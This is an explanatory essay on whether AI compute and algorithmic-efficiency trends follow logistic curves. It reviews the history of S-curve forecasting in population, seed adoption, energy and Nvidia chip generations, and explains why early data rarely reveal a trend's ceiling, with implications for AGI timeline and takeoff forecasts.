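# Do AI compute and efficiency trends follow logistic curves, and what that means for takeoff forecasts

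## The question and the quantities it concerns

AI forecasters estimate when artificial intelligence will reach particular levels of ability and how quickly it will move from one level to the next. Much of this work extrapolates from the resources used to build AI systems. Chips deliver more speed per dollar, companies buy more of them, and researchers find ways to get better systems from the same amount of computation. For roughly a decade, these inputs have grown exponentially, meaning by about the same factor each year. A forecaster who assumes this growth will continue can calculate when the total will pass the amount that advanced AI seems to require.

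No physical quantity can grow exponentially forever. Many technologies have instead followed a logistic curve, also called a sigmoid or S-curve. Growth starts out nearly exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. If the inputs to AI follow such curves, a forecast depends heavily on how high the ceilings are. A ceiling just above today's level could prevent present methods from producing advanced AI, while one a million times higher might make no practical difference.

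### What goes into a model

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs containing billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers by running the program over a large body of data and correcting its errors, a process called training. Training consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions. Each of these operations is a FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson mentions a past training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Because these totals are so large, forecasters often count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so a hundredfold increase is 2 OOMs.

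Price-performance is the computing speed, in FLOP per second, that a dollar of hardware buys. The number of operations a buyer gets also depends on how long the chip runs, but forecasters often leave out running time and count FLOP per dollar directly, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) does. Training compute is then dollars spent times FLOP per dollar. But *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, lists longer training as a source of growth, alongside more chips and better chips.

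Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method reaches the old result with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a threefold gain each year, at which a training run that needed 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) instead uses the term for the amount of compute itself, which falls as methods improve. Despite the name, gains in algorithmic efficiency include those from better training data, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests may account for most of them.

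Effective compute combines all of this. It is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, or, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts it, the raw computation that would give the same performance without any algorithmic innovation. The measure always needs a base year. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP with the software of 2025 might be worth ten with the software of 2020. Written out in full:

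effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

In an example with invented figures, a laboratory spends $100 million on a training run when each dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the run uses 10²⁵ FLOP. A few years later, the laboratory spends three times as much, each dollar buys twice as many FLOP, and better algorithms need only a fifth of the compute for the same performance. The new run uses 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the old algorithms would need 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to match its performance. Effective compute has therefore grown 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 times. In orders of magnitude (OOMs), the contributions add instead of multiplying, with about 0.48 from spending, 0.30 from chips and 0.70 from algorithms, for a total of 1.48.

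If spending instead stays at $100 million and the other factors grow as before, effective compute still grows tenfold, which is two-thirds of its growth in the previous example, measured in OOMs. A ceiling on one factor therefore slows the growth of effective compute without capping it, and effective compute saturates only if every factor has a ceiling.

Multiplying the factors is a simplification because it treats them as independent. Some algorithms help more in large training runs than in small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each input, improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. Laboratories get this kind of gain only as their training runs grow. If spending stalled, some of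 the fivefold algorithmic gain in the example might not appear either, and the loss would then exceed one-third.

### Timelines and takeoff speed

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. Forecasters most often name artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as AI that could perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* shows the usual method for a compute-based timeline. The user projects investment and price-performance, which together give the physical FLOP available each year, then adjusts for algorithmic progress to get effective FLOP. The model compares effective FLOP with an estimate of how much the target level requires and outputs a probability for each year. This method assumes that enough effective compute would produce the target level without a wholly new approach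 to AI.

Takeoff speed is how fast AI moves from one stated high level of ability to a much higher one. In older debates the two levels were human-level AI and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Davidson measures from an earlier point, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020), to the point when AI could automate all of them. An estimate for one pair of levels does not apply to the other, and quite a few disagreements about "fast" and "slow" takeoff arise because people are measuring between different levels.

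Davidson's basic calculation is distance divided by speed. His best guess is that the higher level needs 4 OOMs more effective compute than the lower one. If effective compute grows by half an OOM a year on average, getting from the lower level to the higher one takes eight years. It takes less time if AI speeds up the research along the way, and his report is largely an attempt to work out how much less.

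This calculation uses no calendar date. AI might reach the first level in 2028 and then need eight years to cross the gap, or it might reach the first level in 2045, after a long period of scarce chips and thin funding, and cross in one year because AI systems by then do most of the research. Takeoff is faster in the second case, but AI reaches the higher level ten years later. *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that combining short timelines with slow takeoff explains much current disagreement about risk, because many people who are not particularly worried expect AGI very soon but expect it to take very long to transform the world. Others favour an early start and a slow crossing, and *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for it. Forecasters who care about both questions publish separate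 dates for successive milestones. For example, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives one date for an AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers and another for an AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything.

The two questions are separate, but their answers are probably correlated. Davidson argues that if AGI needs little compute, the gap before it is smaller, and companies can cross much of it just by giving one training run a larger share of the world's chips. Early arrival then goes with fast takeoff. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* likewise predicts a slower takeoff if full automation of AI research comes only around 2045. However, for a given difficulty of building AGI, a gradual takeoff brings the date forward, because AI that becomes useful well before it reaches the high level attracts money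 and speeds up research sooner.

A ceiling can therefore change one answer without changing the other. If spending plateaus before AI reaches the first level, the arrival date will be later. If algorithmic efficiency has a ceiling well beyond that level, the ceiling may leave the arrival date unchanged and affect only how far and how fast AI improves afterwards.

### Slowing down is not levelling off

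A quantity that stands at 1 today and has been doubling every year could keep doing so, or it could slow to doubling every two years, which is still exponential growth. It could also grow linearly, adding the same amount each year. Or it could turn out to be on a logistic curve and level off, here at an arbitrary ceiling of 100.

| Future of the trend | Now | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
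|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every year | 1 | 4 | 32 | 1,024 | about 1 million |
| Slower exponential, doubling every two years | 1 | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Linear, adding 1 each year | 1 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 21 |
| Logistic, with a ceiling of 100 | 1 | 3.9 | 24 | 91 | just under 100 |

Only the logistic curve has a ceiling, yet it runs ahead of the slower exponential for the first thirteen years. Even the linear trend passes 100 after 99 years. The slower exponential reaches 1,000 in about twenty years and the logistic curve never does, although both fall far short of the original trend.

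A falling growth rate is thus weak evidence of a ceiling. The linear trend grows by 100% in its first year and by 10% in its tenth, yet it has no upper limit. Shrinking yearly additions would be a stronger hint, but not proof, since a quantity that gains one unit each time its age doubles adds less every year and also has no limit. A trend can also grow quickly when its ceiling is near. The logistic trend grows by about 60% in its sixth year, though it starts that year already at a quarter of its ceiling. Logarithmic axes, where each step up is a multiplication, can add to the confusion because they show exponential growth as a straight line and make linear growth bend over as if it were approaching a limit.

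Public arguments about AI often treat evidence of slower growth as evidence that progress will soon stop. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips has dropped since 2023 from about sixfold a year to 2.5-fold. At the new rate, computing power still grows exponentially and doubles every nine months. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI at work inside OpenAI and Google handles much shorter tasks than influential forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. If he is right, those forecasts are too fast, but progress is not necessarily about to stop. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) rejects the exponential and fits an S-shaped curve instead, but leaves open whether progress will plateau.

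### Should a forecast include the end?

Everyone in this debate agrees that exponential growth ends. The disagreement is about what a forecaster should do with that fact.

One camp thinks forecasts should include an end to growth. They argue that growth uses up resources such as money, electricity, skilled people or the easier ideas, so a model without an end is certain to fail at some point and gives no warning of when. Assuming exponential growth needs a defence, like any other assumption. A forecaster who gives a ceiling and a date, with wide margins, will probably be wrong too, but others can examine and correct the forecast. People who see only a rising line may also make plans that depend on it rising forever. The mathematics supports this camp up to a point. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes how an exponential can fit the start of an S-curve very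 closely while some further effect, such as overcrowding in a population, begins too small to notice and later dominates.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander agrees that exponential growth must end, but argues that this doesn't help forecasters, because the growth need not slow at the time of their analysis or below the level that matters. He gives the example of solar power, where forecasters kept expecting yearly installations to flatten, but they kept growing. The slogan that every exponential becomes a sigmoid is compatible with a ceiling of 100 or a ceiling of a billion, which would support opposite conclusions. Knowing the process behind the trend would help. An epidemiologist who knows how readily a disease spreads and how many people can catch it has grounds for estimating roughly where the case count will stop.

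Where no such knowledge exists, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend can be expected to last about as long again as it already has. In his version, a trend that is *a* years old has a chance of *s*/(*a* + *s*) of ending within the next *s* years. If the current era of AI scaling began in 2019 and is seven years old, the chance that it ends within two more years is 2/9, or 22%. The figure depends on the chosen start date (a 2017 start lowers it to 18%), and by design the rule uses no knowledge of AI beyond the trend's age. Alexander offers it as a default for people who distrust the detailed models.

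He puts the burden of proof on those who say that AI will never reach some particular level, but it seems to fall also on anyone who extrapolates a trend for ten years, since they are claiming that nothing will break it in that time. The longer the extrapolation, the more support that claim needs. An exponential is a good model over a limited range, as Forethought notes, provided the forecaster has some reason to think that the range covers the whole forecast. Anyone who places a ceiling on a trend, or argues that the ceiling is far off, has to say which resource runs out, how much of it there is and how quickly the trend consumes it. For data centres, forecasters know enough about costs and construction to attempt this. They know much less about the supply of new research ideas, or about why larger training runs produce better models.

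## Logistic growth and technological substitution

The logistic curve is the simplest model of growth that slows because it uses up its own room. Take bacteria in a dish. While food is plentiful, each one divides at the same average rate, so the population *y* grows exponentially: dy/dt = ry, where *r* is the growth rate. Now suppose the dish can feed only *K* bacteria. When *y* of them live there, the fraction of room left is 1 − y/K. If the growth rate per bacterium falls in proportion to the room left, then

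dy/dt = ry(1 − y/K)

When *y* is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. When *y* reaches *K*, the bracket is zero and growth stops. The population adds the most per hour, *rK*/4, at the inflection point, *y* = *K*/2.

To solve the equation, follow the ratio of room used to room left, y/(K − y), instead of *y* itself. The logarithm of this ratio rises at the constant rate *r*, so the ratio grows exponentially for ever, even though *y* does not. Starting from y₀, this gives

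y(t) = K / (1 + ((K − y₀)/y₀) e^(−rt))

If *y* starts at 1 with a ceiling of 100 and r = 0.69 a year, it reaches 50 after 6.6 years and 99 after another 6.6. The curve is symmetric because the model makes the strong assumption that the proportional growth rate falls linearly as *y* rises. Finite resources alone do not imply this, since a population could also grow at full speed until its food ran out and then crash.

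The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published the equation in 1838 and later used it to estimate how many people Belgium could hold. His estimate was 6.6 million in 1845 and, with a modified equation, 9.4 million in 1847. Nearly 12 million people live there now. Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed, two American scientists, rediscovered the curve and in 1920 fitted it to the US censuses from 1790 to 1910, which gave a ceiling of about 197 million. Their curve stayed within about 4% of each census through 1950, but the population passed the ceiling in the late 1960s and now exceeds 330 million. In both cases the forecasters inferred *K* from the growth so far, and their estimates were too low.

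### From populations to seed corn

Economists later applied the same curve to the spread of new products. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted logistic curves to American farmers' use of hybrid seed, which comes from crossing inbred lines of corn. He did this for each state and for smaller crop reporting districts. Griliches (1960) summarises such a curve with three numbers: its origin (the date when use begins), its slope (how fast use spreads) and its ceiling (the final level). He explained the differences between areas largely by profit. Seed companies went first to the areas where they expected to earn most, and farmers switched faster where they gained more from the new seed. The ceilings also varied, because in some places part of the land never switched to hybrids.

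Edwin Mansfield, another economist, asked in 1961 how quickly firms follow an innovator. Let *f* be the share of firms that already use a new machine. Each remaining firm is more likely to adopt it when more of its rivals have done so, because it can see that the machine works and is losing business to them. New adoptions therefore depend both on how many firms there are to copy and on how many are left to do the copying:

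df/dt = bf(1 − f)

This is the logistic equation with a ceiling of 1. Mansfield tested his model on 12 innovations in four industries. According to Marchetti and Nakicenovic's *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (1979), adoption in Mansfield's model is faster when an innovation is more profitable and slower when it needs a larger investment.

### The Fisher–Pry model

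Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, set aside the reasons for adoption and kept the curve. Their model covers a new technology that replaces an old one in the same use. If the new one has a share *f*, the old one has 1 − f. They assumed that once the new technology has taken a few percent, it goes on to replace the old one completely, and that the ratio of the two shares grows exponentially along the way. Taking logarithms gives

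ln(f/(1 − f)) = a + bt

The left-hand side is a straight line with slope *b* when plotted against time, so a forecaster can draw the line through past data and extend it. The slope also determines how long the share takes to rise from 10% to 90%. Over that range the ratio f/(1 − f) grows 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9, which takes ln 81 / b, or about 4.39/b.

In an invented example, a new kind of furnace has 5% of its market in 2020 and 20% in 2024. The logarithm of the ratio rises from −2.94 to −1.39, an increase of 1.56 in four years, so *b* is 0.39 a year. The furnace passes 50% in the middle of 2027 and takes 11.3 years to go from 10% to 90%. The substitution curve forecasts a share of 54% in 2028 and 85% in 2032. Assuming instead that the share keeps quadrupling every four years would give 80% in 2028 and an impossible 320% in 2032.

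Substitutions differ greatly in speed. *The Automobile Road to Technological Change* (Nakicenovic, 1986) reports that steamships had 1% of the American merchant fleet's tonnage in 1819 and did not pass 90% until the 1920s. Cars replaced horses within a few decades. Fisher and Pry's curve fitted many such cases very well, including substitutions in steel, turpentine and paint production. But these were completed substitutions, and a product that reached 3% of its market and then faded would not be among them. The good fits are therefore weaker evidence than they seem for the rule that once a substitution reaches a few percent, it will go to completion.

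Adoption can also be asymmetric, because the last users to switch may be those who gain least from switching, and they may hold out for a long time. For such cases forecasters can use the Gompertz curve, which biologists have often fitted to the growth of plants and animals. Its equation is dy/dt = ry ln(K/y), and its inflection point comes at about 37% of the ceiling instead of 50%. On a Gompertz curve, going from 50% to 90% takes nearly 1.6 times as long as going from 10% to 50%, while on a logistic curve the two take equally long. The choice of curve matters even more when nobody knows the ceiling. If the true curve is a Gompertz, a forecaster who assumes it is logistic and doubles the value at the inflection point will put the ceiling about a quarter too low.

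### Several energy sources at once

In the 1970s, Cesare Marchetti and Nebojsa Nakicenovic of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis proposed treating wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power as technologies competing for one market. Fisher and Pry's model has only two competitors, and with more than two, the shares cannot all follow logistic curves and still add up to 100%. Marchetti and Nakicenovic therefore let every source but one follow its own logistic curve, up or down, and assigned the rest of the market to the oldest source still gaining share. If coal has fallen to 30% while gas has risen to 15% and nuclear power to 2%, oil gets the other 53%. As the newer sources grow, oil's share peaks and starts to fall. A rule based on the curvature of the line then sets the date when oil begins its own logistic decline and gas becomes the source that gets the remainder.

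They tried the method on about 300 cases and found close fits throughout. For the world as a whole, a new source took about 100 years to go from 1% to 50%, and depressions and wars disturbed the pattern only briefly. They wrote that it was as though the system had "a schedule, a will, and a clock". In their most striking test, they fitted the curves to data from 1900 to 1920 only and compared the result with what had happened by 1970. The largest error they mention, for natural gas, was about 7 percentage points. However, they had worked out their rules from a historical record that included those fifty years, so the test was not a blind forecast.

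*The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Marchetti, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 1978) also offers two explanations for the regularity. Fleck, a member of the group, treated the spread of a technology as the sum of many small, unconnected decisions, much like the spread of flu. That produces a logistic curve, but its parameters can only be measured after the spread has begun. Peterka gave a financial explanation, assuming that an established technology must, on average, pay for its own expansion out of its profits.

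The simplest version of Peterka's argument takes a few lines. Let *p* be the market price of a unit of energy, *c* the cost of producing it and *k* the capital needed to add one unit of yearly output, the same for both technologies. A technology that reinvests its profit grows at the rate (p − c)/k. Subtract the old technology's growth rate from the new one's, and the price cancels:

b = (c_old − c_new)/k

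The ratio of the two outputs thus grows exponentially at rate *b*, as in Fisher and Pry's model. If the new technology saves $50 a year for each unit and capacity costs $1,000, *b* is 0.05 and the technology's share takes 88 years to rise from 10% to 90%. If capacity costs only $200, it takes under 18. This helps explain why change is slow in energy, where plants and pipelines are expensive. Short disturbances might not matter, since Peterka found that only the average values of the costs affect the long-run path. The model's weakness is that the average cost advantage has to last for decades.

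### How the forecasts turned out

Marchetti and Nakicenovic were cautious about prediction and called their main interest historical, but they extended their curves to 2050 and listed where they disagreed with other forecasters of the time. The table compares their expectations for the world with rounded shares of primary energy, which is energy counted at its source, before conversion into electricity or petrol. Published figures differ by a percentage point or two because statisticians use different methods to convert nuclear and renewable electricity into equivalent amounts of fuel.

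| Source | Forecast in 1979 | Actual share, 2000 | Actual share, mid-2020s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | Relatively rapid phase-out | about 25% | about 27% |
| Natural gas | Dominant over the next 50 years | about 22% | about 24% |
| Nuclear power | 6% in 2000 (10% in a faster case), then rising | 6–7% | 4–5% |
| Solar, geothermal and fusion | Negligible for 50 years | under 1% | 1–3% |

The model fails most clearly on coal. Coal's share was lower in 2000 than in the 1960s, but it then rose for about a decade, mainly because China was building coal-fired power stations and steelworks. The model could not produce this rise because, in it, a source never recovers once it has begun to decline. Gas grew substantially in absolute terms but still ranks third, behind oil and coal.

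The nuclear figure for 2000 was almost exactly right, but the model did not produce it. Nuclear power's share in the 1970s was too small to fix a slope, so Marchetti and Nakicenovic chose a cautious one after looking at the plants under construction and on order. They also warned that outside money often pushes a new technology quickly to 2% or 3% of the market, and that growth slows once the technology has to pay its own way. A logistic curve through 1% in 1971 and 6% in 2000 reaches 24% in 2025. The actual share fell instead, even though nuclear power had passed the few percent at which Fisher and Pry assumed a new technology's success was assured.

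The forecasts for single countries were bolder. Oil had spread through West Germany in about a quarter of the time it took worldwide, and the curves implied that it would virtually disappear there as an energy source by 2000. Oil still supplied more than a third of reunited Germany's energy that year. In *Patterns of Change*, Nakicenovic (1985) projected that gas would be the leading energy source in the United States after the 1980s, and that oil's share would be about 30% by the end of the century. In 2000 oil had about 39% and gas 24%. His forecast for steel was more accurate. He expected electric furnaces to overtake the basic-oxygen process within two decades, and they did so in the early 2000s.

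Nakicenovic noticed that shares sometimes left their long-term trend lines for more than twenty years and then returned, and he suggested that the recent deviations in American coal and gas might end the same way. This may be true of some deviations, but expecting all of them to be temporary makes the model hard to correct, because it would take decades to find out that one was permanent.

### Shares and levels

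Even where it failed, the energy work had one advantage over Pearl and Reed's. The forecasters did not have to estimate the highest possible value, because a share cannot exceed 100%. If a new technology fully replaces an old one, the curve also levels off at 100%, and forecasters have to estimate only its slope and date from the data.

A technology's share may peak below 100%. In the world energy data, no source got beyond 60% to 70%, because the next one arrived before the takeover was complete, and Griliches needed a separate ceiling for each area. But any error in the assumed ceiling is bounded, because a share must lie between 0% and 100%. Levels, such as a population, a speed or a quantity of computing power, may well have limits too, but we can't find them by arithmetic alone.

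If the two numbers in the furnace example, 5 in 2020 and 20 in 2024, were the speed of a machine in arbitrary units instead of a market share, the ceiling would be unknown. Logistic curves with ceilings of 25, 100 and 1,000 all pass through both points, but for 2032 they give 25, 85 and 252. A market share must follow the curve with a ceiling of 100 if replacement is going to be complete, whereas two speeds are not enough to choose among the three curves. A longer series often helps less than one would expect.

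When Marchetti and Nakicenovic plotted the amount of each fuel that the world used, they saw stretches of exponential growth but no consistent pattern they could put into an equation. They found one only when they plotted each fuel's share of the total. In Germany, two world wars, a depression and partition had large effects on total energy use but rather little on the shares, presumably because these shocks affected all the fuels together and so largely cancelled out in the division.

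The same is true of merchant ships over a longer period. Steam's share of the American fleet followed an S-curve to above 90%. According to Nakicenovic, the fleet's total tonnage rose almost a hundredfold between about 1800 and 1970. A forecaster could not have predicted how large ships would become from the curve for steam's share, however well it was fitted. Ships also kept growing after steam took over, because builders went on improving engines, hulls and materials.

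Training compute, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency are levels, so anyone fitting a logistic curve to them has to estimate the ceiling, either from the trend itself, as Pearl and Reed did, or from separate knowledge of what will run out. Hundreds of successful substitution curves do not help with that estimate, because they describe shares, whose ceiling is already known to be 100%. Some of these levels can be turned into shares, for example by dividing spending on AI by the output of the whole economy, but the 100% ceiling is then so far above any plausible spending that it hardly constrains a forecast.

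### One chip generation replacing another

The share model does fit some questions about AI hardware, such as how quickly a new generation of chips displaces the last. Epoch AI has estimated how the computing power of all installed Nvidia data-centre chips divides between generations. Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, succeeded Ampere. Its share rose as follows:

| Quarter | Hopper's share | ln(f/(1 − f)) |
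|---|---|---|
| 2023, first | 3% | −3.48 |
| 2023, second | 9% | −2.31 |
| 2023, third | 17% | −1.59 |
| 2023, fourth | 33% | −0.71 |
| 2024, first | 49% | −0.04 |
| 2024, second | 59% | 0.36 |
| 2024, third | 69% | 0.80 |
| 2024, fourth | 77% | 1.21 |

A straight line through the last column has a slope of 0.65 a quarter and accounts for 97% of the variation. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% takes 6.7 quarters, or about 20 months. The fit is good by the standards of this literature, but the slope falls from about 0.92 a quarter during 2023 to 0.42 during 2024. A forecaster who fitted a line to the four quarters of 2023 would have expected Hopper to hold 95% by the end of 2024, but it held 77%.

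Part of the reason is that these are shares of all chips in use. Ampere chips kept running after customers stopped buying them, so Hopper's share could grow only as fast as new purchases diluted the older chips. Ampere peaked at 87% at the end of 2022, just before Hopper arrived, much as coal and oil peaked below 100%. The data are also rough. Epoch AI inferred the mix of generations from known computing clusters, which cover only about a fifth of Nvidia's sales, and Ampere's estimated share jumps from 3% to 24% in one quarter.

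Sales respond faster, as expected. Epoch AI puts Blackwell, Hopper's successor, at about 33% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2025, and at nearly 70% of data-centre computing revenue in the next quarter. The two denominators differ slightly, since the first includes networking equipment. Taken at face value, the two points give a slope of 1.56 a quarter and a 10%-to-90% time of less than nine months. The same line puts Blackwell at 92% one quarter later, but sales of Hopper chips went up again that quarter. The replacement was still nearly complete within the year. By January 2026 the B300, an improved Blackwell chip, brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

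The next substitution has just begun. In August 2026, Nvidia expected its new Vera Rubin systems to make up about 20% of data-centre revenue in their first quarter of sales (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*). They brought in $20 billion (Shilov 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), or 19% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported. A slope can't be estimated from one data point, but using Blackwell's, as Marchetti and Nakicenovic borrowed slopes for nuclear power, would put Rubin at just over half of revenue in the quarter that ends in January 2027 and at about 84% in the one after. Those figures are probably too high, since Blackwell itself did not keep up that pace.

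Chip sales may follow the curve less closely than seed corn did, because seed corn spread through the separate decisions of thousands of farmers who watched their neighbours, while a single company, Nvidia, largely sets the pace for chips. Nvidia chooses when to stop making an old chip, and its output depends on how fast suppliers can deliver parts. US export controls can also cut sales suddenly, as they did when they ended some sales of the special versions Nvidia sold in China from one month to the next.

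Even with a perfect forecast of these shares, we would not know how much computing power will be installed. Total installed computing power grew about fourfold while Hopper's share of it rose from 3% to 77%. In the last quarter of 2024, Hopper's share rose by only eight percentage points, but the computing power of installed Hopper chips grew by more than 40%.

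## Why early data rarely reveal the ceiling

The growth rate of a logistic curve falls in proportion to y/K, the fraction of the ceiling already reached. At 1% of the ceiling, the rate is 1% lower than at the start, and at 10% it is 10% lower. The curve also falls below its initial exponential by the same fraction, so at 10% of the ceiling it is 10% below that exponential. Estimates of the world's computing power are rarely accurate to within 10%, so a gap of this size could easily be measurement error.

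In practice the gap looks even smaller, because the forecaster has to estimate the exponential from the same data. Suppose a quantity follows a logistic curve and would double every year without a ceiling. It is measured perfectly once a year, and the sixth reading is 10% of the ceiling. The best-fitting exponential (by least squares on the logarithms) grows by 96% a year and comes within 2.3% of all six readings, so a forecaster with these data would have little reason to suspect a ceiling. Yet the inflection point is only about 3.2 years away, because the ratio of room used to room left doubles every year and takes log₂ 9 years to rise from 1/9 to 1.

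With perfect data, a forecaster could still calculate the ceiling. A logistic curve has three unknowns (growth rate, ceiling and starting level), so three exact readings determine it, as Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, point out. Writing z for 1/y, three equally spaced readings give

1/K = (z₁z₃ − z₂²) / (z₁ + z₃ − 2z₂)

Readings of 2.70, 5.26 and 10 in successive years give a ceiling of 100. A small error in the last one changes the answer completely:

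| Error in the last reading | Calculated ceiling |
|---|---|
| 5% too low | 33 |
| 2% too low | 56 |
| None | 100 |
| 2% too high | about 500 |
| 5% too high | none (growth looks faster than exponential) |

More readings average out some of the noise, but only if the true curve is logistic. Sandberg and his co-authors also consider S-curves that slow down in other ways. In one family, growth is purely exponential until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, and then slows. Even an infinite number of perfect readings below that point would fit any ceiling more than twice as high as the last reading. Similarly, if a new product's first buyers behave differently from everyone else, early sales may carry no information about how many other buyers there will be. Fitting a logistic curve to such data will still produce a definite ceiling, but that ceiling comes from the choice of curve.

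Early data can at least set a lower bound on the ceiling. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) examines simulated measurements of spheroids, which are small balls of cells. Measurements from the first five days were enough to estimate the growth rate, but showed only that the final size had to exceed the sizes already observed. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), readings from the early and middle parts of a logistic curve gave a better estimate of the growth rate and starting size than the same number of readings spread over the whole curve, but left an extremely wide range for the ceiling.

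### What an unknown ceiling does to the date

The date of the inflection point is much less sensitive than the ceiling. Early data fix the present level y₀ and the growth rate *r*. The ratio y/(K − y) starts at y₀/(K − y₀), grows at rate *r* and equals 1 at the inflection point, which therefore arrives after

t = ln((K − y₀)/y₀) / r

When the ceiling *K* is far above the present level y₀, a logistic curve with growth rate r reaches its inflection point after very nearly ln(K/y₀)/r, or log₂(K/y₀) doubling times. Doubling *K* therefore delays the inflection point by only one doubling time. A quantity that stands at 1 and at first doubles every year reaches the inflection point after 6.6 years if the ceiling is 100, after 7.6 years if it is 200 and after 16.6 years if it is 100,000. A thousandfold error in the ceiling shifts the date by about ten doubling times (2¹⁰ is 1,024), which is seven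 and a half years if the quantity doubles every nine months, as the computing power of newly sold AI chips has done lately.

Two forecasters can therefore disagree enormously about a trend's ceiling and still expect it to slow within the same decade or so. Conversely, placing the inflection point three doublings too early, which is a small error for a long-range forecast, puts the estimated ceiling at one-eighth of its true value. Both results assume that growth keeps its original rate until the ceiling begins to matter. If the trend first drops to a slower exponential for some unrelated reason, the same difference between ceilings puts the expected slowdowns more years apart.

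### How fitted curves have performed

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Debecker and Modis made about 35,000 fits to simulated data, varying the noise and the length of the record. When the data covered at least half of the curve's range and each reading was accurate to better than 10%, the error in the estimated ceiling was below 20% with 90% confidence. But data that cover half of the range already reach the inflection point, where only one more doubling remains before the ceiling. The simulated data also came from true logistic curves, so the 20% doesn't include the risk that the real process follows some other curve.

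Estimates of the ceiling tend to be too low. Modis, who estimated he had fitted 15,000 to 20,000 logistic curves to historical data, warned in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007) that fitting programs generally have this bias. He tried to correct for it when forecasting the number of American Nobel laureates, but ten years later his forecast was still 18% too low. In *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models* (1997), Van Den Bulte and Lilien studied the Bass model, an S-curve for new products in which some people buy independently and others imitate them. Estimated ceilings were often close to the last observed number of buyers. Across 12 innovations, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5% when observed adoption rose by 10%. In their simulations, the estimated ceiling could be 20% too low even when the model was correct. For real innovations,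 adding parameters to make the model more flexible made the estimates drift more.

The table of three readings suggests part of the reason. An error in one direction gives a ceiling that is too low but plausible, while an equal error in the other direction can give an absurdly high ceiling or none at all. Forecasters are likely to discard the absurd and missing ceilings, which would leave estimates that are too low on average.

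Underestimating the ceiling also makes the inflection point seem too early. Sandberg and his co-authors simulated an epidemic and refitted a logistic curve as new cases came in. Until the real inflection point arrived, the estimated one kept moving later as the forecast date did. They see the same pattern in forecasts of peak oil, when world production starts to decline. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert expected the peak between 1985 and 2000. Other forecasters have repeatedly predicted an imminent peak since then, but production kept rising. The oil forecasters had plenty of data and good reason to assume a finite supply, though not all of them fitted S-curves directly.

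Choosing a better curve helps less than one might hope. Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam found 29 growth models in the literature and tried to pick the right one for simulated data. In *Technological Forecasting* (1998), they report that identifying a class of plausible models was easier than identifying the best one, and that combined forecasts tended to beat the individual models. In *Applications of Diffusion Models in Telecommunications*, Meade stresses that the model that best fits past data is not necessarily the best forecaster. He also lists the high uncertainty of forecasts made before the inflection point as a weakness of the whole approach.

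Meade and Islam's work on telephones is more encouraging. *Forecasting with growth curves* (1995) compares 17 models on 25 series from 15 countries, fitting each model to 20 years of data and testing it on the following 10 or 11. The simple logistic and Gompertz curves did significantly better than more elaborate ones. In *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations* (2001), Meade and Islam concluded that a forecast with a fixed ceiling estimated from the data is difficult to beat. But forecasters can recognise an implausible ceiling for telephones because a country has only so many households and offices that might want one, and they have no such check for training compute.

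Epidemics are an even better-understood case, since the process is known and new data arrive daily. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a standard epidemic model, extended to include people in lockdown, to Spain's COVID-19 cases from 1 to 29 March 2020. The model matched the data well, and growth was visibly slowing. Yet the fit gave only a 26% chance that cases would peak at all under the existing lockdown. In the other 74% of outcomes, growth slowed but stayed exponential. Cases peaked around 18 April, but that doesn't make the 26% wrong, because the government tightened the lockdown on 30 March, which changed the process the model described.

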